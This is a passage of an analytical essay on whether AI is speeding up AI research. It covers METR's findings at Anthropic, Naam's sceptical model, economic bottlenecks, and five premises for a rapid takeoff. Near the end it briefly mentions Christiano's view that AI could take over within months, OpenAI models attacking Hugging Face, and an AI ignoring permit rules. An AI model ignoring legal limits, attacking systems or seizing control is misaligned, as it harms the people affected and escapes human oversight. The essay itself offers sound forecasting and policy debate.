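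METR assessed the cause of the change separately and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the largest. METR's subjective estimate of AI's share, 80 percent, applies to October 2026, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed among themselves about the share. One researcher described a plausible mechanism for AI's effect. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and with AI they tried far more of them.

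In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which was reasonable given the results of the 2025 trial.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are a serious weakness, but METR was free to disagree with Anthropic, and did. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using figures in the private version of the same report, METR calculated that one early indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"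 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but said that overall progress probably wouldn't increase as much. In November the company published measurements of what its agents could do unaided. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

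OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, show a break from the earlier trend, but the Epoch index and METR's own capability index don't. In a research note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output. A model could then get much better at predicting the next word without gaining as much from long reasoning. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, and until someone tests it, faster progress on one measure doesn't show faster progress in general.

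### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster they have become.

AI models improve partly because training compute grows and partly because methods get better. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important and that growth in experiment compute hasn't sped up, so labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months at the higher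 pace, the required increase in labour might be about tenfold.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because both numbers are very uncertain and the calculation depends on how much labour matters compared with experiments. On Todd's figures from the spring, where 1.6 times the labour gives 1.2 times the progress, doubling the pace would take only about a sixfold gain in labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Even that is far more than the 1.6-fold gain Greenblatt had estimated a few months earlier. So either AI's usefulness rose very quickly during 2026, or METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high, or researchers' labour matters more than these models assume.

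### Ramez Naam's estimate

The best-known numerical case against an imminent intelligence explosion is Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published on 27 September, five weeks before METR's report. Naam is a science-fiction writer and technology forecaster who predicted the fall in the price of solar power. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but he concludes from current data that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

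He argued that AI systems do worse on real research than on benchmarks, and that large increases in their output bring much smaller increases in progress. He also argued that keeping up the pace has taken exponentially more resources and that ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the old rate of progress. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration, and he used OpenAI's internal data as evidence that the loop was weak. He then built these points into a model that compares the strength of the loop with the break-even point described by Cunningham and colleagues.

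Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures were less discouraging. Taking engineers' reports at face value, they estimated a 9 percent gain in research effort per index point, more than half of the 15 percent needed. Naam's estimate corresponds to a gain of only about 1.5 to 3 percent per point. At that rate, researchers would have become 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points that Cunningham and colleagues considered, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate in the spring. Much of the difference between the two results can therefore be explained by how far one believes engineers' reports about themselves.

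Naam's weakest assumption is that the strength of the feedback loop today is a good guide to its strength under full automation, which is the situation he set out to assess. While people still do part of the work, they slow down the rest, as in Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute over tools that improve tools. The feedback could become much stronger as AI takes over the last human tasks, or weaker if the remaining improvements are harder to find. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, called himself agnostic and said that Naam's case necessarily rested on many assumptions.

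METR's finding weakens Naam's case but doesn't refute it. If METR is right about Anthropic, Naam can no longer argue that there is no acceleration anywhere. If Cotra is also right that researchers there now work about ten times as fast, the loop is much stronger than Naam estimated. Suppose, as a guess, that the internal models of October were 25 points above the model that Cunningham and colleagues started from. A tenfold gain over 25 points is about 10 percent per point, or roughly two-thirds of the break-even figure, so the loop would still fall short, but by less than a factor of two.

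Naam replied to the new evidence on 21 November with his comparison of forecasts and in-house work at OpenAI and Google. His ratios imply that models had 80 percent reliability only on tasks up to about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, whereas extending METR's benchmark results gave 26.7 hours. He also called it irresponsible of Anthropic to withhold the strongest evidence while warning that AI would soon double its pace.

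Critics answered that Anthropic may simply be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The second objection matters because the required reliability is so high. If one request in ten is impossible, a model must succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and if more than one in five is impossible, it can't reach 80 percent at all. But impossible tasks can't explain why models fail more often as tasks get longer, unless long tasks are also more likely to be impossible. Naam's data are good evidence that AI still needs close supervision at OpenAI and Google. They are weaker evidence about whether supervised AI has made research faster, which METR measured only at Anthropic.

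### Activity and finished work

More code does not always produce more software that people want. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find users. In March 2026, METR asked open-source maintainers to review code that recent AI agents had written and that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

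An AI company may turn more of its code into results than other companies do, because its researchers can use a program the same day without selling it to anyone. But they can also run many experiments that lead nowhere. METR's comparison of models is therefore more informative than the eightfold increase in code, even though the latter is easier to measure.

Another approach is to count discoveries. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records to investigate whether language models had raised the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records capture finished work, but the number of security flaws found depends partly on how many people are looking, and a count gives a trivial result the same weight as a great one. New algorithms are the most directly relevant to AI research, but companies keep many of their best ones secret.

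The largest change came after that study. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and in October posted solutions or progress on 372 of them. Williams recounts that in November a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others verified the proof.

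Mathematical discovery has clearly accelerated, and AI is the reason. But this could have happened even if AI itself had been improving at a steady rate. Suppose a model gains ten points of ability every year, and three hundred problems require a score between 100 and 110. The model solves none of them for years, then solves all of them in a single year. The mathematical results show that AI can find new ideas when someone else has posed the question and a computer can check the answer. Those conditions hold for some AI research, such as making a program run faster, but rarely for deciding which line of research to pursue.

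### A one-off gain or a continuing acceleration

A doubled pace can come from a single improvement in how a company works or from a feedback loop that keeps getting stronger. The Anthropic data can't yet distinguish between the two, as the table shows. In all three columns, models start from the old pace of about 15 points a year and gain 29 points in twelve months. In the first, they jump 14 points early and then continue at the old pace. In the second, the pace rises at once to 29 points a year and stays there. In the third, the pace climbs steadily from 15 to 43 points a year over the twelve months and keeps climbing.

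| Months since October 2025 | One jump | Steady faster pace | Rising pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21.5 | 14.5 | 11 |
| 12 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 18 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 54 |

METR's unreleased models are evidence against the first column. The second and third columns differ by at most 3.5 points in the first year, and a new version of the same model can add more than 1.5 points by itself, so a few models aren't enough to reliably tell a faster but steady pace from one that keeps rising. The two columns would be more than ten points apart by April 2027, though Anthropic's decision to delay its next big training run will complicate the comparison.

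Cotra points out that the doubled pace can last only if AI's help keeps growing, or if compute or staff grow faster instead, so a lasting speedup would itself be informative. If AI made researchers ten times as productive once and then never helped them any further, they would work through the easier ideas quickly, each new one would take more effort, and progress would slow towards its old rate. If AI's help grows fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, Cotra warns, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

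## What a sound argument for rapid takeoff must show

METR found that research at Anthropic has sped up, probably because of AI. Anyone who concludes from this that superintelligence will arrive within a few years and then transform the world has to defend several further claims. People on both sides often leave some of these claims unstated.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyze 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In 76 percent of cases, the argument depended on at least one premise the speaker hadn't stated. Speakers left about 9 percent of their factual claims unstated, compared with about a third of their claims about cause and effect. The paper also compared the views of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy on the risk of extinction. The two agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed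 about how fast new abilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures. More facts about today's models won't settle a dispute like that unless they bear on one of the causal claims.

### The five premises

The argument that self-improvement will cause a rapid takeoff and transform the world has five premises.

1. AI can do the whole of AI research, including choosing what to try.
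2. More AI labour speeds up progress even when compute is limited.
3. Returns diminish slowly enough, for long enough, to reach superintelligence.
4. Each round of the loop can get shorter.
5. The gains are general, and they reach the world outside the laboratory.

The fourth premise can be weakened a little. Rounds of a fixed length would be enough if they were short and the gains were large, as in Ord's account of growth that is explosive but stays finite. Even if a premise fails, a takeoff could still happen, because people might reach superintelligence through ordinary research.

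The table shows the treatment of each premise in the main cases. "Argued" means that a case includes reasons for the premise, and "estimated" means that it includes numbers for it, whether or not the reasons and numbers are good.

| Case | Whole of AI research | Labour despite limited compute | Slowly diminishing returns | Shorter rounds | General, and reaches the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
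| Good, 1965 | Assumed | Skipped | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Argued | Skipped | Assumed | Argued | Assumed |
| Kurzweil, 2001 and 2005 | Argued | Skipped | Argued | Argued | Assumed |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Argued | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Argued in part |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Assumed | Skipped | Argued | Assumed | Argued |
| *AI 2027* | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Assumed | Estimated in part |
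| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Assumed | Argued | Estimated | Argued | Skipped |
| METR on Anthropic, 2026 | Not tested | Measured in part | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The older arguments are mostly about whether a machine could become a researcher, and least about what extra researchers would achieve. None of the first five includes a defense of the second premise, although experiments already needed scarce machines in 1965. Altman's and Musk's announcements would be marked "skipped" in almost every column.

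### Evidence for the first four

The best test of the first premise would be to give a team of AI systems and a team of leading researchers the same chips for six months, let each team choose its own experiments, and compare the models they produce. METR's data come from a company where people still chose many of the experiments.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks people will keep a role even if AI can do every task anyone can specify, because someone will still have to do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to write down as an instruction. He points out that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need programmers and ship products only moderately faster. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering side of AI within a few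 years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier to run but won't make the resulting models very different in kind.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who disagrees. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because a computer can check the answers in both, and that wherever AI has been able to practise on checkable problems, it has passed the best people within a few years. This is a good reason to expect rapid gains, but while a computer can often check a proof in minutes, testing a training method at full scale can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. No AI can practise thousands of times on problems like that, so it would have to practise on small experiments, which works only if their results predict those of large ones.

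To test the second premise, a company could hold its compute for experiments fixed, add AI researchers, and see how much faster it improved its algorithms. The data on Anthropic can't show this because its supply of chips was growing too.

For the third, the evidence has to cover many rounds of improvement. Smith also summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, even while progress accelerated. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Most careful believers accept that, so the dispute is about whether AI lowers the price of research faster than the amount of research needed grows. If each unit of progress takes twice as much research as the one before, but AI cuts the price of research by three-quarters in the meantime, the next unit costs half as much.

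Companies could supply the evidence for the fourth premise by publishing how long each training cycle takes, as Ord suggests. If the cycles kept getting shorter, that would support an accelerating loop. If they stopped shrinking at three months, a takeoff within weeks would be very unlikely, but twelve cycles would still fit into three years.

### From the laboratory to the economy

The fifth premise requires, in part, that skill at AI research carry over to medicine, management and everything else. An AI that became much better at running a hospital without new data from hospitals would be good evidence for this, but Tadepalli doubts that it will happen quickly.

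Even an AI with every mental skill would depend on slow steps elsewhere in the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so more of one can't make up for a lack of another. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. Power stations have become only modestly more efficient, because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much work they can get from heat. As a product gets cheaper, people also spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements to it matter less.

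A simple calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, all done by people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. AI then does some of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks.

| Tasks AI takes over | Output compared with before | Yearly growth if the change takes 20 years |
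|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 times | 0.2% |
| 50 | 4 times | 7% |
| 90 | 100 times | 26% |
| 99 | 10,000 times | 58% |

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so on these assumptions free and unlimited software would make the country only about 4 percent richer. But the same calculation gives enormous growth once AI does most of the work. It overstates AI's effect by ignoring land, energy and materials, and the last few tasks may well be the hardest to automate.

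Aghion and colleagues prove that such an explosion would occur, with incomes becoming infinite at a finite date, if machines did all the research and existing knowledge helped them do more of it. In a version of their model where tasks can replace one another more easily, automating half the tasks in production and half in research can be enough. They also consider a superintelligence that is good only at thinking. If physical work remains essential, its direct effect on output may be modest. It would have a much larger effect if it invented better ways to do physical work, until it reached limits set by nature.

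Jones and Tonetti (2026) add dates to the argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They found that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does, so most of the benefit of automation comes from giving machines more tasks. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth between then and 2023. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, AI continues the broad historical pattern, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, and incomes become infinite in about 2060, once machines have taken over the last slow tasks.

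Charles Jones, who worked on both studies, calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and expects its abilities to keep growing rapidly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth in Jones's fast scenario reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, which would double the economy in under six years. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mostly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

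*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) is a useful reply to the model. Coey objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI ideas improve AI, and it draws on more than forty years of data, in which the last few years of AI progress count for little. It leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invested in them, while the number of people grows slowly. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

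These objections weaken the dates much more than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti's history of automation is also shaky, because they relied on ChatGPT to determine which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". But aiming research at a bottleneck helps only if someone can remove it, and no amount of investment in digital workers will shorten a five-year drug trial to a month.

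### Deployment and manufacturing

Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, distinguishes improving AI models from changing the economy in Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*. He expects models to improve faster, but says that when machines do 95 percent of a process, the other 5 percent can limit its speed. People can sometimes work around a bottleneck, but that also takes time. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies invented far cheaper ways to make medicines, but spent years on trials and regulation before they changed the industry.

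Krier imagines someone asking an AI for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The AI pays a second AI to build a data centre, the second pays a third to mine the metals, and the third pays a fourth to build a fusion reactor for the mine. Machines do 99.9 percent of the trading in this economy. Krier says it could grow very fast without waiting for human customers, but would still have to deal with biology, courts, property rights and power grids. He expects very high growth eventually, but doubts that the wider economy will grow faster than exponentially this decade.

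His example partly undermines his argument. A person who sets the goal and approves the cure slows only the first and last steps, while the mines and reactors in between can grow as fast as machines can build them. He also assumes that the AI systems follow instructions, but a system that ignored permit requirements wouldn't be delayed by them.

The programmer George Hotz, whose company comma makes hardware for cars, raises a simpler objection in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). He writes that making a chip takes three months even though people are barely involved, so smarter workers wouldn't shorten the wait. He also points to suppliers sending the wrong part, a device failing after twenty minutes, and the cheap boat from China, which takes three weeks regardless of the customer's intelligence.

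This is a good argument against a takeoff in days, but a much weaker one against a takeoff that lasts a few years. Each chip takes three months to make, but a factory has many thousands in progress at once. A company could also put better software on the chips it already has. Building a new factory is a more serious obstacle, since it takes years and needs machines that only a few suppliers can make.

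In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delays at every stage, from inventing a method to building products to getting people to use them. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to spread. AI has already spread faster than they did, partly because a company can update a model for millions of users overnight, but hospitals, factories and power lines can't be changed that quickly.

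Evidence for this part of the fifth premise would include falling construction times, robots that build more robots at a profit, and rising output in industries that depend on physical work. Slow economic growth today is only weak evidence against it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) says growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the slow tasks, so growth could look ordinary until quite late.

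### Errors on both sides

People often present evidence for one claim as if it proved another. Narayanan lists the claims they confuse. A company can delegate a task to AI without fully automating it, automate the task without automating the whole process, and automate the process without speeding up progress. Faster progress needn't lead to recursive self-improvement strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Critics also switch definitions, for example when they show that AI has no human-like mind and conclude that it can't do research.

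People extended curves without asking what drove them long before computers existed. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling of coal production in 1904 and later applied it to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but coal production was almost no guide to how fast human thought would advance. Modis made the opposite mistake when he derived ceilings on internet use from the shape of other curves. A forecaster who knows what drives a trend at least knows where to look for signs that it will break, such as birth rates in the case of population.

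Another mistake is to assume that faster progress means unlimited progress. Believers often treat a single speed-up as the start of an endless series, although the effect of a one-off gain would fade. Some critics make the same mistake. They prove that infinite intelligence is impossible and conclude that a rapid takeoff is too, even though a takeoff would need only a finite number of improvements.

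Both sides also argue from motive. Fisher and Severini note that the investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed people who worry about AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) answers the claim that money explains the warnings by pointing out that industry insiders with interests of their own are spreading it. That exposes a double standard, but it doesn't show that the warnings are correct, because people with money at stake can be right or wrong about how quickly returns diminish.

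Sceptics are especially prone to assuming that whatever slows progress will stop it. Scarce chips, slow factories and harder problems all slow progress, but anyone who says they prevent a rapid takeoff has to estimate how much they slow it. In the calculation above, ten tasks that AI couldn't do kept output finite but still allowed it to grow a hundredfold.

### How much proof each side owes

The burden of proof depends on how strong the claim is. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think a radical transformation is inevitable from those who, like Bostrom, think it likely if certain conditions hold. Vinge belonged to the first group. In 1983 he wrote that the process leading to the singularity could not yet be predicted and was "not important". But to show that nothing will prevent the singularity, someone would have to explain how it will happen.

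A forecaster who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 33 percent chance. The total is 59 percent if each premise gets 90 percent, and 3 percent if each gets 50 percent. Estimating each premise without assuming the earlier ones would make the total too low, because the truth of one premise can make later ones more likely. For example, if AI can do all of AI research, it can probably also look for ways to shorten training.

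Sceptics often start from the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The philosopher Dan Williams gives it as one general reason to doubt what he calls the "superintelligence perspective", which predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history. The rule is sensible, but its weight depends on the premise. It has worked badly for forecasting what AI can do, as when the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a mathematics gold medal. It has worked much better for economic growth, which stayed within its usual range through the arrival of computers and the internet. The fifth premise therefore needs more evidence than the first.

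Anyone who says a rapid takeoff will happen must defend all five premises. Anyone who says it won't happen must give good evidence that at least one premise fails and that ordinary research won't produce the same result quickly. Someone who says only that it is unproven has much less to defend, but can't then act as if the chance were zero.

### Believing in a takeoff and preparing for one

Williams is broadly sympathetic to "responsible AI scepticism". Sceptics of this kind doubt that self-improvement will soon produce superintelligence and transform the world within a few years. But they accept that AI is advancing rapidly and that machines could in principle do anything people can, and they don't dismiss models as fancy autocomplete or predict that progress is about to stop.

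He sets two limits on this position. First, he knows of no conclusive sceptical argument, so sceptics have to allow that the believers may be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on what societies decide. Second, the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and change more gradual than believers expect, but their proponents agree with believers about where AI is heading. The second limit is well founded, since Krier and Jones, for example, both expect AI to change the economy profoundly.

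Believing in a takeoff therefore requires different evidence from preparing for one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage in a rapid takeoff. On average it pays for itself if the chance of a takeoff is above 1 percent. If it cost $50 billion, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. Requiring companies to report their training times costs little, so a small risk is enough to justify it. A long halt to AI development would need a much larger risk to justify it, because it would delay medicines and other benefits. Paul Christiano, whose ideas influenced Alexander's account of growth, has called for a pause. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Someone who believed that would find even a long pause worthwhile, while someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might support only measures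 like the reporting rule.

Narayanan suggests regulating the fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people involved. He thinks this is easier to regulate than superintelligence or the amount of compute a company uses. Governments could prepare such a rule without first agreeing on whether the loop would cause an intelligence explosion.

Smith wrote in November that he increasingly doubted the value of arguing about an intelligence explosion, which he thought might be the wrong frame for AI safety. His view has good support, because steady progress can also be dangerous. People still directed the development of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. If Anthropic's pace stayed at double its old rate, five years would bring as much progress as ten did before, and people would face many of the same dangers without an explosion. Even Newport, who denies that Anthropic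 and OpenAI can build superintelligence, writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that trying to build it can do damage. But speed still matters, because legislators and security teams who can adapt to a new kind of attack in two years may be helpless if they have two months.

Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because an attacker only has to break one link in a chain. An AI that was superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else would do little for economic growth, but it could help a criminal break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.
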